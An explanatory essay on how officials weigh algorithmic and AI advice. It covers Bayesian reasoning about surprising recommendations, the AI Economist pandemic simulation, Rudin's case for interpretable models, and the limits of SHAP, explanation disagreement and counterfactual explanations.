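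The way the researchers expressed an effect also influenced officials' recommendations. In the eviction scenario, the city's eviction rate is 6%, and the standard deviation across similar cities is 3 percentage points. A fall to 4.5% can be described as a drop of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Officials were more likely, by over 10 percentage points, to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the percentage change than when they saw either of the other measures. Anyone who presents a model's results to a minister also has to choose how to express the effect.

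Officials in the conjoint responded to the size of a programme's estimated benefit and hardly at all to how reliable the estimate was. This is a problem for recommendations based on models, because a simulation can produce a very large estimate if its assumptions are generous enough. The conjoint did not measure what participants already thought about eviction programmes, so it cannot show whether prior opinions override evidence. The sample also limits the result, because fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, only 2.5% of participants were elected, and more than a third were frontline workers or other staff.

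*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* helps to reconcile this with the experiment on 232 officials. It reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians treated correlations and imprecise estimates as less informative, but a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the effects were large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. Bergan's officials saw an obvious contrast, while Spohn's had to find the evaluation method in a table with 15 rows.

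Officials may also respond to the quality of evidence when someone else has already judged it. According to The Fulcrum's *Evidence based decision making*, state decision-makers were 22% more likely to support a programme when it had rigorous research behind it and an "evidence based" label.

Who delivers a recommendation can matter to officials as much as what it says. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues arranged for think tanks and newspapers of opposing ideologies to tell local policymakers about the same cost-effective, non-ideological policy. Adoption was 65% higher when the sender's ideology matched the policymaker's. In *Local knowledge, formal evidence, and policy decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2025) found that policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect on school enrolment 5 percentage points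 smaller if a local expert recommended it.

Research can still change officials' views. In *How research affects policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked Brazilian municipal officials how well an early childhood programme would work in their own area, then showed them the result of one randomly chosen study. The officials changed their estimates, and the researchers found that such information can also change policy.

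### When contradiction moves people more

A much larger data set seems to support the opposite conclusion from the police experiment. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

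People who were almost certain moved the most when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, and those who had put it at 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. People who leaned only slightly away from the AI's answer moved by about 8 points. People who were nearly certain hardly changed their belief when the AI agreed with them.

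Kovach and colleagues fitted several rules to this behaviour. In one of the best, people take "more likely over 21" to mean a probability of at least about 68%. Anyone already above that level keeps their estimate, and anyone below it moves 41% of the way there. Someone at 2.5% therefore moves up by about 27 points, and someone at 45% by about 9. The rule describes averages, though, and people varied a lot. They left 79% of all their answers unchanged, and 32 of the 377 people never changed one.

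The disagreement with the police study comes partly from what the researchers measured. A participant whose confidence that the AI is right rises from 2.5% to 31.8% has changed their view a lot but still thinks the AI is probably wrong. That participant would make the same choice as before between two places to send a patrol car, and might also give the advice a low trust score. Selten's study measured ratings and choices, so it could not detect a change in belief that left the decision the same.

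The two groups also held different kinds of beliefs. Participants typically took four seconds to judge a stranger's age, and had no professional pride or political loyalty at stake. Their average age was in the thirties, while the officers were 48 on average, had been trained in how robbers escape, and mostly had experience of it too. A belief formed in four seconds, even one as extreme as 2.5%, may be easier to shift than a milder one formed over twenty years.

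Expertise may not be the full explanation. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data on professional radiologists who received an AI's probability that an X-ray showed a disease. When the AI's prediction was fairly confident, the radiologists also seemed to revise their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme view, although they gave it too little weight overall. Nobody has tested this in officials by asking them for a probability before and after they receive a model's advice on a question they care about.

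### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

For some years researchers argued about whether people have a general attitude to advice from computers. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which they called "algorithm aversion". Logg and colleagues (2019) used the term "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people preferred advice from an algorithm under some conditions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) treats both as real and notes that later researchers moved on to what affects reliance, such as past experience, explanations and whether users can modify the output.

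Whether advice is labeled as human or algorithmic now seems to matter less than either term implies. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in how people responded to algorithmic and human advice. In a 2022 study, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Kovach and colleagues plotted the data and found that people revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels. Himmelstein and Budescu found in 2023 that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict whether or how they use it.

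People tend to give too little weight to advice from other humans too, so an official who ignores a model may be ignoring it for the same reason they ignore other advice. In a forecasting game about municipal tasks, Liu and Sinchaisri gave 69 participants recommendations from two AI systems, and on average participants still kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

### When it is reasonable to discount surprising advice

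An official who disbelieves a recommendation can also be reasoning well. Suppose an officer is 90% sure that some robbers will pass place A and not place B, and that officers this sure are right 90% of the time. A new system recommends B. The officer thinks it equally likely that the system picks the right place 90% of the time and that it picks at random.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such robberies, a good system advises on 500 and a useless one on the other 500. The robbers pass B in 50 of each 500. The table counts only the cases in which the system recommends B.

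| System recommends B | Good system | Useless system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbers pass B | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Robbers pass A | 45 | 225 | 270 |
| **Total** | **90** | **250** | **340** |

The robbers pass B in 70 of these 340 cases, or 21%. The advice should roughly double the officer's original estimate of 10%, but the officer should still go to A. If the officer knew the system was the good one, B would be right in 45 of 90 cases, and the two choices would be equally good.

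The surprising recommendation should also lower the officer's trust in the system. Only 90 of the 340 surprising recommendations come from the good system, so the chance that the officer is using the good system falls from 50% to 26%. If the system had recommended A, that chance would have risen to 62%. A rational officer would therefore rate matching advice as more trustworthy than surprising advice. Selten and colleagues found this pattern and read it as a sign of confirmation bias, but sensible doubt about an unfamiliar system would produce the same result in their experiment.

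The defence fails if the officer's confidence is undeserved. Suppose that officers who feel 90% sure are right only 60% of the time. The system would then recommend B in 460 of the 1,000 cases and be right in 280 of them, or 61%, so the officer should go to B. The officer doubts the system equally in both versions, so the answer depends on the officer's own track record, and few officials know theirs. An officer who trusts the system less after every disagreement, and never learns where the robbers went, can also end up distrusting a system that was right.

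The same arithmetic gives a benchmark for the photographs. The AI labeled 82.5% of the people over 21 as "over 21", and 30% of those under 21, so the label was 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that number. A probability of 2.5% (odds of 1 to 39) should therefore rise to 6.6% (odds of 2.75 to 39), but participants who started at 2.5% went to 31.8%. Someone who started at 45% should have gone to 69%, but participants near 45% moved up by only about 8 points.

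By this benchmark, participants overreacted to the AI when they were sure and underreacted when they were unsure. The benchmark assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, and that "2.5%" was a well-founded belief. The second assumption is probably wrong, since first guesses fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. Participants may therefore have been wise to move far from a confident guess that they had formed in four seconds.

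### What an explanation would have to change

For someone who reasons this way, an explanation matters only if it changes how reliable the model seems in the case at hand, or how reliable their own view seems. The police explanations did little to change either. General accuracy figures may have little more effect. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and those participants revised their beliefs much as the others did. The uninformed half had guessed 67% on average, which was fairly close. The researchers suggest that people may need to know how accurate the AI is in cases like the one in front of them, and how much its information overlaps with their own.

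An explanation probably won't change a firm prior view unless it addresses the belief that supports it. The staff who lowered a correct forecast of property sales believed that every sale needed a mortgage. A fuller account of the model's equations might not have changed their minds, but a count of recent buyers who paid cash could have. If an objection is partly about values, as it may have been for conservatives who doubted the strong evidence on cash assistance, a better explanation of the evidence can resolve only part of it.

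An official has good reason to disbelieve a recommendation when they know something relevant that the model does not take into account. Suppose a police officer knows that a bridge closed this morning, and the system's explanation shows that its map is a month old. The officer should ignore the recommendation, and the explanation is useful here because it lowers the officer's trust. But if the explanation shows that a traffic camera has just recorded the robbers' car heading for B, the officer should go there, even if robbers usually go somewhere else.

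Agreement is a harder case than disagreement, because an official who already likes a recommendation has little reason to read the explanation. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct a system's errors if they make the same errors themselves. Shared errors are likely when a system learns from officials' past decisions. For example, a system trained on records of where police caught robbers might recommend the motorway mainly because officers have always looked there.

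## What can be learned from a recommendation whose rule can be read?

A rule short enough to read would help an official catch the mistake if a police system recommended the motorway only because officers had always looked there. In 2021, researchers at the software company Salesforce tried to produce readable recommendations for how strict American pandemic restrictions should be and how much the federal government should pay people to get through them. Salesforce's accompanying page, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, describes the work as a proof of concept that was not designed to inform real policy. It still shows clearly what an official can and cannot learn from a readable rule.

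### A simulated pandemic

The researchers built a simulation of the United States during COVID-19 and fitted it to real data. Each of the 51 state-level actors (the states and the District of Columbia) sets how strict its restrictions are, and a federal actor sets subsidies, which are direct payments to residents. Stricter restrictions slow the virus but put people out of work. Subsidies raise incomes but cost the federal government money.

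All the actors learned through two-level reinforcement learning. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used the same method to design income taxes. The people in its simulated economy learn to do as well as they can under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes work best given how people respond. In the pandemic version, the states keep adjusting to the subsidies while the federal actor adjusts to the states.

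Each actor tries to raise a welfare score, which is a weighted sum:

welfare = a × health + (1 − a) × economy

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much health counts relative to the economy.

The tax study used deep neural networks, which have too many weights for anyone to usefully read one by one. For the pandemic, the team chose a log-linear rule so that people could read its weights. This rule scores each possible action by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

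Suppose the only input is the infection level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its weights are −1 for low restrictions, 0 for medium and 2 for high. At an infection level of 0.5, the scores are −0.5, 0 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 0.61, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 4.33, so the probability of high restrictions is 2.72 ÷ 4.33, or 63%.

| Infections | Low restrictions | Medium restrictions | High restrictions |
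|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 84% |

Some rows add to 99% because of rounding. The rule is called log-linear because the logarithm of the odds between any two actions is a linear function of the inputs. Here the odds of high over medium restrictions are 2.7 to 1 when infections are 0.5, and 7.4 to 1 when they are 1.

Even a rule this small is easy to misread. The weight for medium restrictions is zero, but their probability still falls from 33% to 11% as infections rise, because the high option becomes more likely. Only the differences between the weights matter, so weights of 4, 5 and 7 would give the same table. Somebody who saw three positive weights might conclude that infections make all three options more likely, which is impossible.

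### What the researchers saw in the weights

The researchers plotted the learned weights. The rules that performed well responded strongly to recovery and vaccination rates, which is reassuring because a sensible governor would also consider how many people are immune.

The chart also showed that the rule depended on how much time had passed, which the researchers did not want. Time itself does not cause infections, so a rule that changes course on day 200 because that worked in one pandemic could do harm on day 200 of the next. The welfare score could not have revealed this problem, because a rule fitted to the timing of events in a simulation can score well there. If the rule had been a neural network, someone would have had to suspect the problem and test for it.

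But the chart cannot show why the rule puts weight on time. Time, recoveries and vaccinations tend to rise together during a pandemic, which makes their weights hard to interpret. If two inputs are always nearly equal, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same score as weights of 3 and −2. The first pair suggests that both inputs matter a little, and the second that they have large, opposite effects.

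Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, studied this problem in data on superconductors and glassy liquids. Weights varied widely from one sample to the next, and physically similar inputs received large weights of opposite sign, which can happen even when a model predicts well. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy, made the weights more stable. However, an analyst could still change the pattern of weights by adjusting the strength of the penalty, while the predictions stayed nearly the same. Sharma and colleagues want weights to stay similar across fresh samples before anyone interprets them. For the pandemic rule, that would mean retraining it several times and checking whether the weight on time persists.

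An input can also receive a weight because it corrects another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a medical marker whose normal level differs between men and women. Suppose it runs 10 points higher in men, whether or not they are ill. An accurate model subtracts 10 points for men, so its chart shows a large negative weight on being male, even if men are as likely as women to have the disease. Elapsed time might have been correcting another input in the pandemic rule, and if so, deleting it would have made the rule worse.

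### The results, and a test of the assumptions

In the simulation, the learned rules raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the policies governments actually followed, and left 33 of the 51 state-level actors better off. Subsidies totaled $35 billion under the learned rules, compared with $630 billion in reality.

The 4.7% is a gain in an index that combines health and money, so it does not mean 4.7% fewer deaths. The comparison also favours the learned rules, because they were trained over many runs of a simulation fitted to what had already happened, then tested in that same simulation. Real governors had one attempt, and may have had goals that the welfare formula leaves out.

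The researchers then tested whether the rules depended on exact estimates of how the virus spread. The rules still performed well when the simulation was altered so that infection rates had been overestimated or underestimated. This is good evidence that the rules can tolerate errors in those rates. But the test did not vary the simulation's structure or the definition of welfare. Analysts have broader robustness methods for cases where those are also in doubt.

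### The number that was not in the chart

The most revealing test changed the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, rather than the virus. Quadrupling that weight raised the recommended federal subsidies from $35 billion, an eighteenth of what the government actually spent, to $4.4 trillion, seven times what it spent. Subsidies can help health in a simulation like this because they reduce the economic cost of restrictions, which lets states impose stricter ones.

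An invented example shows how a change of weights can reverse a recommendation.

| | Health | Economy | Welfare with equal weights | Welfare with four times the weight on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50 | 80 | 65 | 56 |
| Plan B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 66 |

With equal weights, *a* is 0.5 and Plan A wins. With four times the relative weight on health, *a* is 0.8 and Plan B wins, even though the evidence about the virus and the economy has not changed.

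The chart of weights does not show which welfare formula was used to train the rule. The formula shapes the rule during training but is not one of the finished rule's inputs, so it has no weight in the chart. A rule trained on different values would have a different chart, and each chart might look sensible on its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about the tax study, where the choice of welfare function affects which tax schedule comes out best.

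Salesforce had commissioned an ethical review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation gives "a veneer of precision and objectivity" and that politicians could adjust its parameters until it produced the policy they wanted. The company therefore left interactive controls out of its public demonstration and required people to register before they could see the code. This made the simulation harder to abuse, but also stopped most visitors from finding out how much the subsidies depended on the weight given to health. Abusing the simulation and checking it both involve changing its parameters, and the difference is whether the person reports all the results or only the convenient one.

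### The case for models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models. She denied that accuracy generally requires complexity when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

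A judge who reads those rules can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh it separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Long questionnaires also make clerical errors more likely. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

In Rudin's view, post-hoc explanations do not solve the problem, because they cannot match the original model everywhere. If one did, people could use it instead of the model. Even an explanation that matches the model closely can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation based on race might reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a defendant would then read that the model had flagged them for being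 black, even though race played no direct part in the calculation.

Reading a model can also make the next version more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Performance improved more when the team could interpret a model, notice false assumptions about the data and correct them.

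Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods did on the same task. Rudin conceded that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack the staff. But COMPAS may not need rebuilding, because its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company didn't keep it secret for commercial reasons.

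Later comparisons mostly support the claim about accuracy. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested seven types of model on a credit-scoring dataset whose providers had believed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate. An interpretable model was the most accurate, at 73.8%. They explain that noisy data usually allow many models to do about equally well, and that some of these are likely to be simple. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, a 2026 audit of heart-disease prediction, reported accuracy of 0.843 for a readable model and 0.844 for the best complex one.

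*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), a study of Danish university admissions, did find a trade-off. It measured how often each method would rank a student who completed a degree above one who did not. Ranking by school grade averages and study programme did so 64.6% of the time, logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) 68.5%, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, 69.6%. Logistic regression achieved most of the improvement, but the last 1.1 points required a model that nobody can read. Rudin's weaker rule would suit this case well, because it would make the ministry say publicly whether 1.1 points were worth using such a model.

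### Replies to the case

Some critics doubt that readable models are as easy to read as they look. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified. The problems with correlated inputs and with corrections support these critics, and *Scrutinizing XAI* lists Rudin's 2018 paper among those that wrongly treat linear models as easy to interpret. The criticism is fair for long weighted sums but weaker for three rules about age and earlier offences.

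Another difficulty is that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time in the credit data and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised one complex model's error by 18% and the interpretable model's by only 1%. For the number of recent credit applications, the increases were 1% and 8%. An official who reads one model therefore learns only what that model relies on. It would be a mistake to treat either model as a guide to what causes people to default, or to design a policy around its largest weight.

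Philosophers have defended post-hoc explanations more directly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts often cannot report how they really reached a judgement, and that people sensibly rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how a model's output would change if the patient's data changed, which is a useful kind of understanding. The paper suggests adding information about the system's reliability, its training data and the reasons for its design, and agrees that post-hoc explanations are not a complete solution.

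Rudin and Hatherley and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin objects to explaining a black box when a readable model would suffice, while Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations for black boxes that hospitals already use. In public services, where the data are often tables of ages, dates and amounts, a readable model seems the right default, as Rudin argues. An agency that wants something more complex should first show what it gains. Experiments can test whether people who can see a model's weights catch more of its errors.

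Neither argument quite fits the pandemic study. Rudin compares models by how well they predict outcomes that analysts can check, such as arrests or unpaid loans. Nobody could check the pandemic rule that way. Its score came from a simulation that used a welfare formula the researchers had chosen, and people cannot read the simulation as they can read the rule. An equally good neural network would have hidden the dependence on time, but an official with only the log-linear rule would still have had to take the $35 billion figure on trust.

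### Explanation in later work on learned economic rules

The planner in the original tax study, a neural network, received data on people's wealth and on the market before it set tax rates. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) later replaced all of those data with a row of ones, and performance did not change. A fixed set of tax rates that anyone could read would therefore have done just as well in that simulated economy. A detailed explanation of how the planner responded to the market would have described responses that made no difference to welfare.

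Gasztowtt and colleagues then asked a language model to choose the economic policy directly, instead of building a more readable rule. They gave it a description of the problem and the results of earlier attempts. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses a language model to set income taxes. In one of its tests, the model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over a version of the US tax system, while a systematic search through variations on a standard economic formula raised it by 114%. People can read the resulting tax schedule, but they cannot read the rule the language model used to choose it.

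Other researchers have used neural networks to discover a good rule and then written a simpler one that imitates it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) does this for people who share resources with their neighbours. Its readable rule keeps people with few connections from running out of resources, rewards those with a middling number for contributing, and redistributes from the best connected. The rule did nearly as well as the neural network, although only with simulated people whose behaviour follows a formula.

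In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on real people. Four players draw on a common pool of up to 200 units. In each round a planner decides how much each player gets, and the players choose how much of it to return to the pool, where it grows by 40%. If the planner gives everybody equal amounts, players tend to keep too much and the pool collapses. If it gives them amounts in proportion to what they returned last time, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing from then on. A neural planner did much better than either rule, but the researchers still found its behaviour hard to explain.

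Researchers noticed that the neural planner shared the pool more equally when it was full, and they turned this into a formula. The formula gives out a fraction *w* of the pool in equal shares and the rest in proportion to past returns, with *w* = (pool ÷ 200)²². When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. The fraction shared equally falls to 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 units, and practically nothing at 100 units. With new players, the formula produced about as much wealth as the neural planner and distributed it more equally. A retrained neural planner later produced somewhat more wealth, but players still preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

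This is encouraging for readable rules, but it does not show that players supported the formula because they could read it. The formula also made their incomes more equal, and in at least one of the experiments Koster and colleagues took care to explain it clearly.

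## What questions can interrogation tools answer about a complex model?

Koster and colleagues replaced a neural network with one short formula, but many complex models have no replacement that simple. Officials can still examine such a model with an interrogation tool, which is any method for finding out what drove a result, what would change it, or why the model ranked one option above another. Most of these tools run the model on many altered inputs and compare the results, so nobody has to read its equations.

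### The rule, the simulation and the world

An official who asks why the pandemic model recommended strict restrictions could be asking about the learned rule, which sets the level of restrictions based on conditions such as the infection rate; the simulation, which calculates how each level affects infections and jobs; or the real world, where people catch the virus or lose their jobs. An accurate explanation of one can be misleading about the others.

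*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example in which an input determines a rule's choice without affecting the result. A driverless car follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, so the car turns right, and the sign fully explains the turn. But the route to the left is just as long, so the sign has no effect on how far the car travels. Gasztowtt and colleagues found something similar in the simulated economy, where the planner did just as well without its data on wealth and markets.

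Differences between a simulation and the world are hard to detect by examining the model alone. Suppose a simulation assumes that closing schools halves infections. Any tool applied to it will show that school closures matter a great deal, even if real closures achieve nothing. Only evidence from outside the model can correct this error.

### What drove this result?

Feature attribution divides a result among the inputs that produced it. For images, the attribution is often a heat map. A popular tool called SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. The method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the result changes each time. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

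Suppose a city's transport model predicts the percentage of commuters who take the bus:

f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab

Here *a* is 1 if the city runs more frequent buses and 0 if it does not, and *b* is defined the same way for bus lanes. With neither measure, 10% of commuters take the bus. More buses alone raise this to 14%, bus lanes alone to 12%, and both together to 22%. The last term is there because extra buses are more useful when bus lanes keep them out of traffic.

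| Order | More buses add | Bus lanes add | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses first, then lanes | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Lanes first, then buses | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7** | **5** | **12** |

The attribution credits more buses with 7 points and bus lanes with 5. The model predicts that more buses would add 4 points in a city without bus lanes and 10 points in a city that already has them. The 7 is the average of these, so it isn't the predicted effect in either city. A minister in the city without bus lanes who has money for only one measure might read the 7 as a forecast that more buses will raise the share to 17%, when the model predicts 14%.

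Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the whole change in the model's output. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, and an input that never changes anything gets none. If analysts add two models together, the credits add together too. These are sensible conditions for fairness, but the division they produce can be surprising. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and none can do so alone, so each party gets a third of the credit.

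The answer also depends on the starting point. If the city already has bus lanes, the package raises the share from 12% to 22%, and the extra buses get all the credit. If it already has frequent buses, the share rises from 14% to 22%, and the lanes get all the credit. The model and the final result are the same in both cases. Analysts often use an average case from the data as the starting point, which may not resemble a minister's actual situation.

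Correlated inputs cause another difficulty, because the method has to assume something about the inputs it has not yet switched on. Suppose a model flags every house built before 1950 and no others. Half the houses are that old. All the old ones have metal pipes and all the newer ones have plastic, but the model ignores pipes. For an old house, the chance of a flag rises from 50%, when nothing is known, to 100%. If the method treats the inputs as independent, age gets all 50 points of credit, but the calculation includes houses that don't exist, such as a new one with metal pipes. If the method uses the correlation instead, age and pipes get 25 points each, because knowing the pipes is enough to predict the flag.

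*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the independent version, arguing that attribution should describe what happens when somebody changes an input, not what people can infer from observing it. That seems right for an official who wants to know how the model works, but changing the model's inputs doesn't show what replacing a real house's pipes would do. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to include the causal links between real-world features, but somebody has to supply those links first. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, likewise argues that repairs to the method introduce causal reasoning and more complexity.

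*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. They found that running the model repeatedly on the question of interest can do better. In the bus example, an official who wants to know what more buses alone would achieve can run the model with *a* set to 1 and *b* set to 0, which gives 14%.

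Attribution is more useful for finding mistakes. In the police misconduct system that Amarasinghe and colleagues describe, investigators may take a long time to rule on an incident, so a model trained on the finished records can learn from rulings that won't be available when it is in use. An analyst who saw the state of the case charted as a leading factor would be alerted to the error. Approximate attribution is enough for this, because the analyst only needs a hint about where to look.

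Attribution can also suggest what to do about a flagged officer. If the main factor is a run of high-stress dispatches, a supervisor might assign calmer ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that such factors are not truly causal and want people who know the work to judge them. If the department sends its most aggressive officers to the worst incidents, for example, calmer dispatches would lower an officer's risk score without making the officer less aggressive.

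Shapley values are also easy to misread when applied to learned decision rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey and colleagues, shows that Shapley values applied to a learned rule explain its decisions but not its performance. When applied to estimates of the rule's future score, they explain neither its decisions nor its performance. A chart of the factors that led the pandemic rule to choose strict restrictions would therefore not be evidence that those restrictions worked, even in the simulation.

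### Why do explanation methods disagree?

Two methods of explaining the same result often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreements. One described a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that it had counted against it.

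Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network with seven inputs, trained on the records of 4,937 defendants. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with twenty inputs, and on news articles, where every word is an input. Public agencies often combine records from several departments, so their models may have far more than seven inputs.

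The bus model shows how methods can disagree without anybody making a mistake.

| Calculation | More buses | Bus lanes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one measure to the current service | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove one measure from the full package | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 12 |

All three calculations are correct. Adding each measure alone leaves out the benefit of combining them, and removing each from the full set counts that benefit twice. Other methods depend on other choices. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the complex model's results for cases close to the one being explained, so its answer depends on what counts as close.

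*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that explanations disagree mostly because methods measure effects differently, and that this has little to do with some explanations being better than others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, agree that which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because every method rests on assumptions. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state those assumptions, including the starting point and what it means for an input to be absent.

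An official can often make more progress by deciding what they want to know. If the council may have to drop the bus lanes from the package, the official needs only the 8 points that would be lost and can ignore the other two numbers in that column.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, one of two equally accurate models may rely more on a building's age and the other more on its pipes. A faithful ranking then has to change when an analyst swaps one model for the other. The analyst can keep the ranking stable by declaring a tie, which may be the most honest answer to give a minister, but the ranking then no longer shows which input matters more.

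People seem to improvise when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed academics and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An analyst could abuse this by trying several methods and showing the minister the most convenient chart.

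Agreement between explanation methods is only weak reassurance, because a developer can produce it on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often.

### What would change it?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result, usually the smallest such change. A program finds it by searching through cases similar to the real one until the recommendation changes. Sensitivity analysis also changes inputs, but it doesn't search for the smallest change that would alter the recommendation.

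Suppose the council will fund the bus package only if the model predicts that at least 20% of commuters will take the bus. The model predicts 22%, so it recommends the package. Suppose the city can also deliver part of each measure, so that *a* and *b* can be anything from 0 to 1. The recommendation flips if the city builds all the bus lanes but delivers less than 80% of the extra buses, or if it delivers all the buses but builds less than 75% of the lanes. Cutting both by 12% would also flip it.

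The council can use this to judge how much can go wrong before the case for the package fails. But there are three correct answers, and if a tool prints only one, the council won't see the other two. Which change is smallest depends on the units. Losing a fifth of the buses is a smaller change than losing a quarter of the lanes when measured as a share of the plan, but perhaps not in pounds.

People don't always prefer the explanation with the smallest change. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that they preferred it in only about 64% of cases. The best answer for a person affected by a decision is one they can act on. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a loan applicant can reduce a debt but cannot become ten years younger.

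A counterfactual can also describe the model correctly but be no help in changing the real outcome. Suppose a university's model predicts which students will drop out, partly from how often they visit the library. A student who would leave the at-risk list after ten more visits could swipe in ten times and leave each time without studying. The student's score would improve, but the student would be no more likely to graduate.

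Learned decision rules make a series of choices over time, so people can ask what-if questions about the past as well as the future. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces EARL, a free software library that combines four methods for answering such questions. One searches forward from the present for events that would change the rule's choice. Another goes back several steps and looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different choice now. Applied to a pandemic rule, the forward search could show a minister what would have to happen before the rule relaxed restrictions, and the backward search could show which earlier actions might have avoided the restrictions.

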